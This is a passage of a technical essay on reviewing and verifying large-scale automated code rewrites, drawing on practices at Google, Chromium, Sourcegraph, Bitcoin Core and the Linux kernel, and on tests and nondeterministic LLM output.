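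One kind of failure would remain, because `fmt.Sprintf` with `"%d"` accepts any integer type but `strconv.Itoa` accepts only Go's basic `int`, and comby doesn't know the types of variables. Suppose a repository's owner sees the failed build and adds a commit that uses `strconv.FormatInt`, which takes a 64-bit integer. Sourcegraph's *Update a batch change* warns that when a new spec overwrites a pull request's commit, it deletes any commits added by hand. This keeps each open pull request identical to the script's output, which helps anyone reviewing the script, but it can also discard a correct fix. So the owner should either merge quickly or ask the author to fix the spec.

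### One repository or many

The three systems differ in where an engineer writes the transformation down, who examines it, and who can merge the result.

| | Google | Meta | Sourcegraph's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the transformation is | Rules for a rewriting tool, plus a short proposal | The codemod and its CodemodService configuration | The batch spec and any scripts it runs |
| Who examines it | Owners of the interface, then a committee | Whoever vets the codemod | Mainly its author |
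| Who can merge | Rosie, after a global approver or code owner approves | CodemodService's diffs can merge with no reviewer, under Blanket AutoAccept | Usually each repository's owners |

A batch spec is the easiest of these to give to a reviewer, because one short file holds the search, the commands and the text of the pull requests. But Sourcegraph's walkthrough has no step in which a second person approves the spec. Each repository's owner must approve a pull request with the edits to that repository and whatever explanation the author put in the template. If the change covers 400 repositories, 400 people may each read a few edits while only the author reads the spec. A company can avoid this by keeping its batch specs in a repository, reviewing them like other code, and linking to the approved spec from each pull request.

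The author also depends on those owners to merge the changes. An author who can push a branch may not have permission to merge it, and a spec can send its pull requests from a fork, a separate copy of the repository. Sourcegraph's *Batch Changes strategy*, an undated planning page, uses the number of merged pull requests as the product's main measure of success. It reports that users have to spend time following up with repository owners after applying a batch change, and that larger changes require more follow-up. Some customers had tens of thousands of repositories.

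Suppose that owners merge 340 of the 400 pull requests within two weeks without a reminder. For each of the other 60, the author has to find the right person, write to them, answer a question and perhaps write again. At half an hour each, that takes 30 hours, while the spec above might have taken an afternoon. Better rewriting tools wouldn't reduce this follow-up time. Sourcegraph's Agentic Batch Changes Beta, in which an AI agent plans the change, can react to what happens to pull requests after they open and revise them until they are ready for approval. This could save some of the back-and-forth over failed builds, but an owner who ignores a pull request will still delay it.

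Separate repositories also change what it means to finish a migration. In the `sleep` example, Google can put `sleep_ms` in the shared repository and every caller can use it at once. With many repositories, each one usually names the version of the library it uses, so a pull request that switches to `sleep_ms` must also move that repository to a version that has the new function. This lets the library's owners remove `sleep` from the next version without breaking anyone, because repositories that haven't switched stay on the old one. But if 60 repositories never merge the pull request, the owners have to keep fixing security problems in the old version or leave those 60 exposed. Wright notes that committing to every repository as fast as possible, to keep the broken period short, stops working as the number of repositories grows.

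## Who should approve the change: one expert or every code owner?

Each shard of a large-scale change needs approval from someone with authority over the files it touches. If the `sleep` change becomes 800 shards, several hundred people may own the affected code. The author can send each shard to the owner of its code, as most of Sourcegraph's customers do, or send all 800 to one global approver, as Google usually does.

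### What owners can add

Code owners may know things that nobody else does, for example that a program runs on unusual hardware or that a customer depends on an odd delay. They also have more reason to review carefully, since they will probably have to repair the program if a bad edit gets through.

Review also keeps owners informed about their own code. Google finds that engineers may not read every email but tend to respond to every code review, and that they sometimes learn new patterns from large-scale changes sent to them. An owner who approves a `sleep_ms` shard learns that the new function exists, whereas an owner whose shard goes to a global approver may first see the name while debugging.

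These arguments depend on the listed owners knowing the code. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) studied popular GitHub projects that name their owners in a file, and found that 79% of the individual owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers. Some may know the code from reviewing it. Chromium expects its owners to have written or reviewed substantial work in their directory within the last 90 days, and regularly removes inactive ones.

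### What one expert can add

A reviewer of the `sleep` change mostly needs to understand the rule, such as whether `sleep_ms` accepts floats and what happens to nested calls. A global approver learns this once, whereas each owner would have to learn it to approve a handful of edits. At Google, an owner's approval normally covers whether the team can maintain the new code and whether the code adds to the team's technical debt. For `sleep_ms`, the answers are nearly the same in every project, so the library's owners can settle both questions before anyone generates an edit.

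Questions from owners also take up the author's time. If 5% of the 800 owner reviews raise a question and each question takes 15 minutes to answer, the author spends ten hours on them. Google therefore asks owners to comment only on problems specific to their code, and not to request related improvements in the same shard. Sending shards to owners can involve many people. One Google migration that used a language model had 306 reviewers. Some owners may never decide, as happened with a large share of pull requests at Bloomberg.

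The compiler project LLVM debated the same issue in a 2017 mailing-list discussion, *Widescale clang-tidy (or similar) based cleanup*. One participant said that reviewing routine loop updates before committing them was a waste of time. Another wanted the whole project to approve the idea behind each cleanup, without individual owners debating whether it was relevant to them.

Wright reports that Google's code owners often gave these changes "only cursory review" because they trusted the infrastructure teams too much, but gives no figures. Google had spent years building that trust, through a good track record and clear answers to common questions, so that teams would accept changes from outside. A cursory approval can mislead people because the record suggests that someone with local knowledge checked the edit. Google now sends owners only the shards that need their knowledge of the code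 and sends the rest to a global approver.

Appajodu and Boyapati report something similar at Salesforce in *Scaling Code Reviews*. AI tools increased code volume by about 30%, but review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell. They concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging properly with those changes.

Google's code owners can appeal to the committee but cannot veto a change. If they could, a single owner among several hundred could keep the old `sleep` function in use indefinitely. A team can also ask to undo a commit that breaks its program. An engineer can create the rollback in seconds, but somebody still has to review it.

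*Contributor roles* for Fuchsia, Google's open-source operating system, lets global approvers waive owners' approval for systematic, largely mechanical changes, and doesn't expect them to know the whole codebase. But Fuchsia tells authors to use global approval sparingly and to prefer local owners unless that would place an undue burden on developers.

### A pattern tool for the `sleep` change

A global approver can't read 20,000 edits any more than an owner could. Instead, the approver writes down what an ordinary edit looks like, lets a program approve the shards that contain nothing else, and reads whatever is left. For the `sleep` change, if the library's module is called `timing`, the program could be this short:

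```python
import re

OLD_CALL = r"(?<![\w.])sleep\("
PLAIN = r"(\d+(?:\.\d+)?|[A-Za-z_]\w*)"   # one number or one name

def expected(line):
    if line == "from timing import sleep":
        return "from timing import sleep_ms"
    return re.sub(OLD_CALL + PLAIN + r"\)",
                  r"sleep_ms(\1 * 1000)", line)

def lines_to_read(before, after):
    old, new = before.splitlines(), after.splitlines()
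    if len(old) != len(new):
        return [(before, after)]
    return [(a, b) for a, b in zip(old, new)
            if b != expected(a) or re.search(OLD_CALL, b)]
```

`expected` works out what each old line should become, converting a call only if its argument is a single number or name. `lines_to_read` compares the result with the codemod's output and returns every line that differs or still contains an old call. If no file in a shard has such lines, the program approves the shard.

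| Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `sleep(5)` | `sleep_ms(5 * 1000)` | passes |
| `sleep(delay)` | `sleep_ms(delay * 1000)` | passes |
| `sleep(a + b)` | `sleep_ms((a + b) * 1000)` | flagged, but correct |
| `sleep(min(delay, 30))` | `sleep_ms(min(delay, 30) * 1000)` | flagged, but correct |
| `sleep(seconds=5)` | unchanged | flagged: the codemod missed it |
| `sleep(10)` | `sleep_ms(5 * 1000)` | flagged: a bad merge |

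The case in the last row could happen if a colleague changed the delay from 5 to 10 after the codemod ran, and someone then resolved the merge conflict wrongly.

This program is deliberately less capable than the codemod. It can't parse nested brackets, so it can't approve a mistake in them. It also flags comments that mention `sleep(5)`, because the codemod doesn't change comments, but the approver can dismiss each one in a few seconds.

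Suppose the program flags exactly the 200 unusual calls from section 1, which take about 100 minutes to read. If those calls are scattered at random over the 800 shards, about 620 shards contain none and need no reading.

The program can still approve a wrong edit that looks right. Suppose a file imports `sleep` from Python's own `time` module, and the codemod changes the call anyway. The edited line matches the pattern, but the file never imports `sleep_ms`, so the edited code crashes when it reaches that line. The approver could prevent this by having the program also flag any edited file that doesn't import from `timing`, but only if they think of that check beforehand.

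*Critics* (Zhang, Song and Kim, 2014) is a research tool that saves the reviewer from writing the pattern by hand. The reviewer selects one edit, and the tool turns it into a template of the code before and after, including relevant surrounding statements. The reviewer can loosen the template, for example by letting a variable have any name. The tool searches both versions of the program and groups the places that match the template before and after the change. It reports places that match only one half of the template as possible mistakes. In the demonstration, a developer replaces print statements with calls to a logging library, and the tool finds a method she forgot to update, which an ordinary diff would not show because nothing in it changed.

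### Chromium's policy

Chromium adapted its published rules from Google's internal process. According to *Chrome Large Scale Changes*, an author must go through Chromium's process if the change will split into 30 or more shards (which Chromium calls child changes), unless the same people own all the affected code.

In Chromium, the author writes a proposal and asks a domain reviewer, usually an owner of the library involved, to approve its technical direction. Chromium wants to hear from anyone who might otherwise demand a rollback halfway through. The proposal then goes to a committee, which aims to reply within two days, and sooner for low-risk changes. The author can ask for approval from global owners, which Chromium reserves for low-risk and uncontroversial changes. If the committee thinks global approval is inappropriate, the author sends the shards to local owners.

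When the committee grants global approval, the author can waive owners' approval for every shard in the change until the last one is merged. (Outside contributors need a Google employee to do this for them.) A second person must still approve each shard. This can be any coworker or contributor with the right to approve code, and they can approve shards in bulk with a command-line tool after spot-checking some of them.

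This is quite different from Google's arrangement, in which the global approver knows the language or library and works with the author to learn what to expect. Chromium's domain reviewer knows the subject but doesn't have to review the edits in detail. Since the second person, who looks at some of the edits, may not know the subject, only the author necessarily knows the subject and looks at the edits. Chromium's arrangement is reasonable for a simple rename, but for the `sleep` change I would want the second person to run something like the program above.

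When shards do go to local owners, an owner can refuse one but has to justify the refusal, and Chromium discourages objections that amount to preferring a different approach.

Until 24 March 2021, according to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*, people making big changes often got one main owner to review the code and only notified the others. Some approved their own changes. Chromium's *Code Reviews* lets the owners of certain core interfaces waive other owners' approval for one-off mechanical updates, to avoid waiting for "rubberstamp" approvals.

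### Hard cases

In security-sensitive code, an owner's review is worth the time even if most reviews find nothing. Suppose a login page waits `sleep(2 ** failures)` seconds after each wrong password to slow down anyone guessing. If a bad edit switches the delay to milliseconds without multiplying by 1,000, the wait after five failures falls from 32 seconds to 32 milliseconds. Legitimate users would notice nothing, but an attacker could guess far faster.

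Chromium allows only people on a security list to review the files that define certain messages between its processes. But its rules for waiving owners' approval list no exception for these files, so the committee has to notice when a large-scale change touches them. An approver can rely less on memory by listing the sensitive directories in the pattern tool and sending every shard that touches them to its owners.

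Chromium's Rubber Stamper, a bot that approves changes fitting fixed patterns, shows why waiving owners' approval needs care. On 1 December 2020, *Add Bot-Commit, Owners-Override label* (Yang, 2020) gave the bot the power to waive that approval. Two weeks later, *Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole* (Yang, 2020) took it away. Chromium's *Rubber-Stamper* (2025) explains that a bot able to both approve a change and waive owners' approval would let anyone who can create a revert silently undo a security fix with no other person involved. The bot still approves clean reverts, by default for up to seven days after the original change, but an owner has to take part. Projects can also list paths that always need a human reviewer.

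Suppose a team runs a nightly simulation with an undocumented script that replaces `timing.sleep` with a fake clock so that the simulation doesn't really wait. After the codemod runs, the team's code calls `sleep_ms`, which the script doesn't replace, and the simulation takes nine hours instead of two minutes. Every edit in the shard looks normal, so the pattern tool approves it. An owner who remembers the script could stop the shard, but one who glances at a familiar-looking diff probably wouldn't.

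The author could find this case by searching for places that mention `timing.sleep` without calling it, then send the related shards to their owners. Copying in the owners of the other shards, without requiring their approval, would let them object with little added work.

A recent Linux kernel change was almost exactly the size of the `sleep` example. According to *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-v7.0-rc1'*, Kees Cook used a Coccinelle script to convert almost 20,000 memory allocations in 8,007 files to functions that take an object's type instead of only its size. In *kmalloc_obj branch for v7.0-rc1*, Cook (2026) describes finding an exception in the code for s390, IBM's mainframe architecture, and adding it to the script's exclusion list. Cook found this local exception himself, and correcting the script dealt with every other instance of it too, whereas an owner who fixed it in one shard would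 have left the rest.

If the codemod's author also approves the change, they will probably write any misunderstanding of it into both the codemod and the pattern tool. For example, if they think `sleep_ms` takes microseconds, both will multiply by a million and every shard will pass. A second person should therefore write the pattern from the library's documentation before looking at the codemod.

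Review software doesn't necessarily stop authors from approving their own changes. In Gerrit, the review tool that Chromium uses, uploading a change doesn't count as an owner's approval by default, but owners can still vote for their own changes unless the project's settings ignore such votes. Chromium guards against this by requiring a second reviewer. Fuchsia has chosen global approvers from the people who often make codebase-wide changes. These approvers know how such changes go wrong, but they may share the authors' assumptions.

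Sometimes one person both writes and approves a change for a practical reason. After the kernel's conversion, Torvalds (2026) said on the kernel's mailing list that he had decided to edit the new calls further himself, because those lines were already changing and waiting would cause more merge conflicts. His edit let callers leave out a common default argument, which is much safer to do alone than rewriting login code.

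### How often owners catch real faults

No published study seems to have counted the real faults that owners catch in the shards of large-scale changes. The nearest evidence is about whether owners take part in review at all, or about ordinary code changes.

Lulla and colleagues found that named owners reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of all pull requests in their data, though many of those pull requests touched no owned files. In a smaller sample of one recent pull request per project, each touching owned files, an owner took part in about 40%. Not every project requires owners' approval, so participation partly reflects how projects use the code-owners feature, and it doesn't measure how carefully owners read the changes.

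It Will Never Work in Theory's *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016) describes research in which code was more likely to have defects after release when a higher proportion of its reviewers lacked expertise. That favours expert review, but for a mechanical edit the expert might be the person who knows the transformation rule. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, suggests using more than two reviewers for security-critical changes. Google finds that reviewers after the first add little, though that finding is about code review in general.

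As a rough estimate, if each fault that slipped through took 20 hours to find and repair, owners would need to catch at least four in the 800 `sleep` shards, or one in every 200, to save more time than the 67 hours they would spend on review. At that rate, reviewers of Google's time-type migration would have caught about 100 faults, but they raised almost no worries about correctness. That migration's tools were unusually cautious, so owners might catch more in a hastier one. And 20 hours is far too low for a fault in a login or payment system, where one catch could justify all 67 hours.

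## How can a reviewer check that the edits really came from the reviewed script?

Approving the `sleep` codemod amounts to approving the 800 shards only if the codemod alone produced them. The author may have run an older version, repaired a few files by hand afterwards, or resolved a merge conflict badly. Someone malicious could also delete the login delay described in section 4 and hope that nobody notices one missing line among 20,000 mechanical edits.

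The most direct check is to run the codemod again on the old code and compare the result with what the author submitted.

### Re-running the script

Developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software behind the Bitcoin network, have automated this check since 2017. The contributor theuni (2017) proposed it in *devtools/net* for changes that are easy to script but produce large diffs. The commit's author puts a Bash script in the commit message. Bitcoin Core's *developer notes* require the message to start with `scripted-diff:` and the script to be between two marker lines.

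One of the examples they recommend is a commit in which Yanofsky (2020), in *scripted-diff*, renamed a data structure and the variables that hold it. This is a shortened version with a clearer name for the helper function:

```
scripted-diff: Rename InitInterfaces to NodeContext

-BEGIN VERIFY SCRIPT-
replace() {
  git grep -l "$1" src | xargs sed -i "s/$1/$2/g"
}
replace 'struct InitInterfaces' 'struct NodeContext'
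replace 'g_rpc_interfaces' 'g_rpc_node'
replace 'm_interfaces' 'm_context'
-END VERIFY SCRIPT-
```

`git grep -l` lists the files that contain the old text, and `sed` replaces it in each one. The full script makes eleven replacements. For every commit of this kind, CI does roughly the following:

```bash
git checkout "$commit^"          # the code just before the commit
bash -c "$script"                # the script from the commit message
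git diff --exit-code "$commit"   # fails if any file differs from the commit
```

Any remaining difference is an error, whether the commit contains too much or too little. Another contributor tried the check on a commit that left out some of the script's changes, and CI rejected it.

The `sleep` codemod is too long for a commit message, but the message can call it:

```
scripted-diff: Replace sleep with sleep_ms

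-BEGIN VERIFY SCRIPT-
git grep -lw sleep -- '*.py' | xargs python tools/sleep_to_sleep_ms.py
-END VERIFY SCRIPT-
```

The author commits the codemod before the edits, so that reviewers can read it and CI still has it after checking out the earlier code. CI re-runs the codemod on that code and compares the result with the author's edits. If the author also deleted `sleep(2 ** failures)` from the login page, the re-run would convert that line instead, and the comparison would print the one line that differs. The check would also catch the bad merge in section 4, where a delay of 10 seconds became 5. It covers the 200 unusual calls that the pattern tool left for a person, because it uses the codemod's own parser.

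Checking 800 shards takes 800 re-runs of the script, each limited to one shard's files and starting from the code just before Rosie committed that shard. The re-runs use only machine time.

### What a match proves

If re-running the script reproduces the edits, that proves only that the edits came from the script. An error in the script, such as multiplying by a million, would appear in the re-run too. When theuni proposed this check, another developer objected that it would give people "a false sense of security".

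The same argument came up again nine years later. In *scripted-diff*, furszy (2026) classified all 394 scripted commits in Bitcoin Core's history and found that 73% renamed things. furszy also wrote that reviewers rarely read the full diff of such a commit, since the system is meant to let them concentrate on the script. Several other contributors hoped this wasn't true. One said he always reads the whole diff, because "a consistent change can still be wrong". Another recreates the change himself and sometimes compares the compiled programs before and after a rename.

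Reading every edit is sensible in Bitcoin Core, where a typical case is a 200-line mechanical diff and a mistake could cost people money, but it isn't possible for 20,000 edits. At that scale, the match between the script and the edits matters more, because only that match connects the code somebody read with the code that Rosie commits. The script also has to be short and plain enough to read properly, partly because running a stranger's script is a security risk. furszy proposed replacing free-form Bash with a few fixed operations, such as renaming a word in a list of files, which would cover nearly all past commits.

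The checker compared the files but ignored whether the script had succeeded. In *lint*, hodlinator (2026) showed this with an empty commit that passed even though its "script" was a nonsense word. If the `sleep` codemod crashed after 5,000 of the 8,000 files and the author committed the result without noticing, the re-run would crash in the same place, the files would match, and CI would report success. The first fix checked only the last command in the script, so a day later maflcko (2026), in *lint*, proposed running the whole script with Bash's error checking switched on.

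### Publishing the rule

Linux kernel developers often publish the rule behind a mechanical change, so that anyone can repeat it. Many of these rules are semantic patches, the name for rules written for Coccinelle. If the `sleep` library were written in C, with functions called `timing_sleep` and `timing_sleep_ms`, this semantic patch would convert every call:

```
@@
expression E;
@@
- timing_sleep(E)
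+ timing_sleep_ms((E) * 1000)
```

The lines between the `@@` marks declare that `E` stands for any expression, including one with nested calls. The rest looks like an ordinary diff, which reviewers are used to reading. The brackets around `E` prevent the `a + b` mistake but produce some ugly output, such as `timing_sleep_ms((5) * 1000)`. A separate rule for constants, placed before this one, would make that output cleaner.

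A real example from February 2026 is only slightly longer. Cook, in *Convert remaining multi-line kmalloc_obj/flex GFP_KERNEL uses*, removed a default argument from memory allocations. The core of the rule is three lines:

```
  ALLOC(...
- , GFP_KERNEL
  )
```

`ALLOC` stands for any of twelve function names, and `...` stands for any arguments that come first. Cook counted 415 files changed by the rule. The commit message includes the whole rule, the command that runs it, and the names of the compilers Cook used to build and boot-test the result.

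The script that converted almost 20,000 allocations (section 4) was too long to include in the commit message, so the Linux kernel's *treewide* commit gives its path in the repository instead. Cook had posted the script, then 109 lines long, as a separate patch in December 2025 and copied in Coccinelle's mailing list. Reviewers could therefore criticise it about two months before it changed any of the 8,007 files. In June 2026 Joe Perches also posted a related script, which would change more than 8,000 places, and asked for objections before anyone ran it.

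To confirm that the edits came from the published script, someone has to run it and compare the result with the submitted edits. The author can make this easier by keeping the script simple. The commit message of Torvalds's *Convert 'alloc_obj' family to use the new default GFP_KERNEL argument* contains a `sed` command so simple that it skips every call spread over several lines. Torvalds accepted these gaps partly because they made the diff easier to check automatically. He also read many of the edits himself and enjoyed the first few hundred, but wrote that with about 15,000 of them, it gets "very old very quickly".

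The kernel's developers now have written guidelines on this kind of disclosure, which cover language models as well. Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which Hansen (2026), in *Documentation*, added in January, contributors should state:

- which tools they used, and which parts of the contribution those tools affected
- the input to the tools, such as the Coccinelle script
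- the prompts, if a single prompt or a short set of them generated most of the code, or a summary for a longer session
- how they tested the result

Purely mechanical changes such as renaming a variable are exempt from disclosure, though the examples of what to disclose include Coccinelle scripts. Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, or maintainers may reject it outright. A maintainer may also suggest a better prompt instead of specific code changes, treating the prompt much as Cook's reviewers treated the Coccinelle script.

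### What can spoil a re-run

The codebase keeps changing while the author waits for approval. Bitcoin Core's check avoids part of this problem by always running the script on the commit just before the scripted one. But when colleagues have edited the same lines, the author has to move the commit onto the newer code. In *doc*, laanwj (2019) recommends ignoring the version control system's attempt to merge the edits and rerunning the script on the new code. This can't produce a merge conflict, and it converts new uses of the old name that a merge would miss. Someone still has to review the result, since the script may now match code that didn't exist when its author wrote it, so the *developer notes* advise limiting a script to the directories where the author expects replacements.

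The kernel conversion shows how hard this gets at scale. An automated service tested the conversion throughout a development cycle, and Cook still found newly written code that conflicted with it. He had also built the kernel for 18 processor architectures, but after the merge Guenter Roeck reported that the conversion broke the build of User Mode Linux, a form of the kernel that runs as an ordinary program. The edits there were exactly what the script was supposed to produce, but they failed because of a variable's declared type.

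The result of re-running a script also depends on tool versions. Sjors (2024), in *Historical scripted-diff failures (trivial)*, re-ran all 313 of Bitcoin Core's scripted commits to date, and six did not pass. Most of the six had small faults such as a missing character in a marker line, but one relied on a formatter that had presumably changed since 2020. Two others passed on Ubuntu and failed on a Mac. A failure rate of 2% over seven years is very good, partly because Bitcoin Core assumes only that scripts run on the latest long-term release of Ubuntu. Specifying a version would similarly improve the Sourcegraph batch spec in section 3, which uses `comby/comby` without a version number. If the author runs it again in a year, a newer comby may produce different edits.

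The script can also change after the edits are made. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'hardening-v7.0-rc6'* updated Cook's conversion script within weeks, so anyone who wants to reproduce the original edits has to fetch the old version from the repository's history. Storing the script in the commit message avoids this problem.

Finally, some edits have to be made by hand, and these have to go in separate commits. In the example that came with theuni's proposal, one commit used a single `sed` command to replace direct uses of a field with function calls, and the next made the field private by hand. According to Torvalds in *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-treewide-v7.0-rc1'*, a small manual whitespace cleanup followed the kernel's conversion, and Cook had spent the previous four releases fixing mismatched types that would have stopped the converted code from compiling. In the `sleep` change, the author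 would convert calls such as `sleep(seconds=5)` by hand in a later, short commit that reviewers would read in full.

### Re-running a language model

An author who uses a language model can publish the prompt, as the kernel's guidelines ask. But if a reviewer gives the same prompt to the same model, the resulting diff may not match the author's.

A language model's output can vary between runs, partly by design. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time.

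LLM inference isn't deterministic in practice, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. In Python, `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0, but `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1. A graphics chip gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data, so the main problem isn't that its many cores finish in an unpredictable order, although that is a common explanation.

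A model's output can vary with the number of other people using the server. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides the sums among cores. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if a model gives `5000` and `5 * 1000` almost the same probability, rounding can determine which one it writes, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

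Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two random runs would match less than 8% of the time.

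Those answers were 1,000 tokens of prose, and a one-line code edit gives a model far fewer chances to diverge. But a large change contains many edits. If only one `sleep` edit in 1,000 came out differently on a second run, about 20 of the 20,000 would differ, and the chance of an exact match would be about two in a billion. CI would then reject almost every commit, even those with no manual edits. A reviewer could read the 20 differences, but could not tell the model's own variations from an edit that the author had slipped in by hand.

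Thinking Machines solved the rounding problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The result can still change with a different chip or software version. A company that runs its own model could therefore get the same edits from a re-run if it also kept the exact model, prompt and source code. A customer of a hosted model can't control other users' requests or when the provider replaces the model. Re-runs are even harder to reproduce with agents, because they read search results and test logs while they work, and a different timestamp in a log is enough to change the input.

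## What do passing tests show about an automated rewrite?

Re-running the codemod shows that the 20,000 `sleep` edits came from the script, and the pattern tool in section 4 shows that most of them look the way an approver expected. Neither check runs the edited programs, but tests do, so once nobody reads the whole diff, tests provide most of the evidence that the programs still work. Wright considers tests particularly important for changes that people didn't write. But each test covers only the cases its author thought of, and few of those authors had a rewrite like this in mind.

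### Which tests run for each shard

For each shard of a large-scale change, Google runs every test that depends on a changed file, directly or through other files, instead of relying on each project's usual choice of tests. Suppose `poller.py` calls `sleep`, `scheduler.py` imports `poller.py`, and `test_scheduler.py` imports `scheduler.py`. An edit to `poller.py` then triggers `test_scheduler.py`, even though `sleep` doesn't appear in that test. Most shards affect fewer than 1,000 of Google's millions of tests.

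When shards affect more tests than that, Google saves machine time by first applying all the shards together and running every test that at least one shard affects. It then tests each shard alone, running only the tests that the shard affects and that failed in the combined run.

Suppose three shards affect 600, 500 and 400 tests. Many tests are affected by more than one shard, so only 700 are distinct. In the combined run, `test_login` and `test_cache` fail.

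| Shard | Tests affected | Tests to rerun | Result with this shard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | `test_login` | fails |
| B | 500 | `test_login`, `test_cache` | both pass |
| C | 400 | `test_cache` | passes |

CI has run 704 tests instead of 1,500. Shard A goes back to the author, and Rosie can continue with B and C. `test_cache` may have failed by chance, or it may fail only when the edits in B and C are both present, in which case it will break once Rosie commits both. CI avoids more test runs as the number of shards grows, because most of these unions of tests already include almost every test in the codebase.

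This method can miss a fault in one shard that another shard hides. Suppose shard A changes a helper function to take milliseconds instead of seconds, and shard B changes the helper's only caller to pass milliseconds. The combined run passes, so CI never tests A alone. If Rosie commits A first, then until B is committed, the program waits a thousandth as long as it should. The two edits have to go in the same shard, so the method is safe only if a person or tool has identified such pairs.

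Google's ordinary changes now get less testing before they are committed. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google's CI system originally ran the affected tests on every change, and by 2012 was running short of machines. According to *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning models now help choose which tests to run before a commit. CI runs the full set of affected tests afterwards, at most once an hour. *Speculative Testing* reports that the usual delay before a broken test starts to fail is one to two hours.

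At the peak rate of the `scoped_ptr` migration, Rosie would commit about 60 more shards in the two hours before anyone learned of the first failure. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Google's recent migration to a new type of processor, Rosie still waited for tests to pass before committing each shard. Section 11 compares early and late checks further, using an example from Bloomberg.

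### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code, perhaps because it depends on a slow network or on which of two threads finishes first. If a shard affects 1,000 tests and each fails falsely 0.1% of the time, the chance of a clean run is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Out of 800 correct shards of that size, about 500 would have at least one failure. A team that runs only 50 such tests gets a clean run 95% of the time, so it has little reason to fix them.

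The usual remedy is to rerun tests that fail. Chromium's CI reruns a failed test up to five times and blocks the change only if every rerun fails. But reruns take time and can hide real faults. The Google Testing Blog describes a 15-minute test that counts as failed only after three failures in a row, so engineers learn of a real breakage after 45 minutes. A bad `sleep` edit might make a program wait 5 milliseconds instead of 5 seconds for another process to start. If the process is ready in time on half the runs, a test that has to fail three times in a row will catch the error only one time in eight.

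For large-scale changes, Google's tools ignore any test that has been flaky recently. Wright says Google trusts a single machine-generated edit more than such a test. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack cloud software, cites an earlier finding that flakiness caused 84% of the cases at Google in which a test went from passing to failing after a commit. Wright accepts that a shard could break something that only a flaky test would detect, but says this happens so rarely that people can sort it out by talking to each other.

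Ignoring a flaky test's failure is safer when the generator rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the test fails falsely 1% of the time, and one shard in 10,000 breaks the code the test covers. When the test fails, the chance that the shard is at fault is only about 1%, so ignoring the failure is reasonable. If one shard in 20 breaks the code instead, the chance is about 84%, and ignoring the failure would be reckless.

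The trade also works better if the generator repeats its mistakes. A codemod that mishandles nested calls will mishandle them everywhere, so reliable tests in other shards will probably expose the fault even if one shard has only flaky tests. (Bugs in the rewriting tool can be harder to spot, as section 7 explains.) A language model, however, may get one file wrong and the next 50 right, and the ignored test may be the only one that runs the bad file.

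For ordinary changes, ignoring flaky tests would hide many real faults. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) examined 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*. In 2,415 of them, at least one test failed on every rerun, which the researchers treated as a real fault. In 1,766 of those builds, about three quarters, every test that revealed the fault had been flaky in other builds. Google ignores only recently flaky tests, and a mechanical edit is less likely to be wrong than a typical Chromium commit, so ignoring flaky tests should hide far fewer faults in a codemod. For edits written by a language model, the Chromium result is probably the better guide.

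### What a reliable test can miss

A test can run the edited line every time and still say nothing about whether the edit is correct. Suppose `client.py` waits five seconds before it retries a failed request. Nobody wants a test to take five seconds, so the test replaces the function with a stub, a stand-in that returns at once:

```python
def test_retries(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(client, "sleep_ms", lambda ms: None)
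    server = FailingServer(times=1)
    assert client.fetch(server) == "ok"
```

The `monkeypatch` feature of the pytest library swaps the function for the duration of one test, and `FailingServer` is a fake server that fails once and then answers. The stub ignores its argument, so the test passes whether `client.py` calls `sleep_ms(5000)`, `sleep_ms(5)` or `sleep_ms(5000000)`. A better stub records the number:

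```python
def test_waits_before_retrying(monkeypatch):
    waits = []
    monkeypatch.setattr(client, "sleep_ms", waits.append)
    client.fetch(FailingServer(times=1))
    assert waits == [5000]
```

This test fails if the codemod doesn't multiply by 1,000. Tests that really sleep are less helpful, because many of them still pass when the delay is too short. If the codemod multiplied by a million instead, they would probably time out and catch the mistake.

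The expected value must also come from outside the code under test. If the last line were `assert waits == [to_ms(5)]`, and both the program and the test used a faulty `to_ms`, the errors would cancel out. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) found a fault of this kind in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the oval path that waiting aircraft fly. Changing a speed in the code from 230 to 200 knots made the path 24% narrower, but the test, which allowed a 6% error, still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. After Canedo based the test on published procedures, it caught 8 more of the 46 faults in the experiment. The evidence comes from one program and one author, but errors would cancel out in the same way in any program.

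Code coverage, the share of lines that tests run, doesn't distinguish between these tests, because both stubs above give the edited line full coverage. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) notes that some earlier studies found only a weak link between coverage and fault detection after controlling for the number of tests. The mutation score, the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests catch, is a better measure. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) studied tests written by language models. When the code under test already contained a bug, as it does after a bad rewrite, coverage was a weak indicator of whether the tests would find it.

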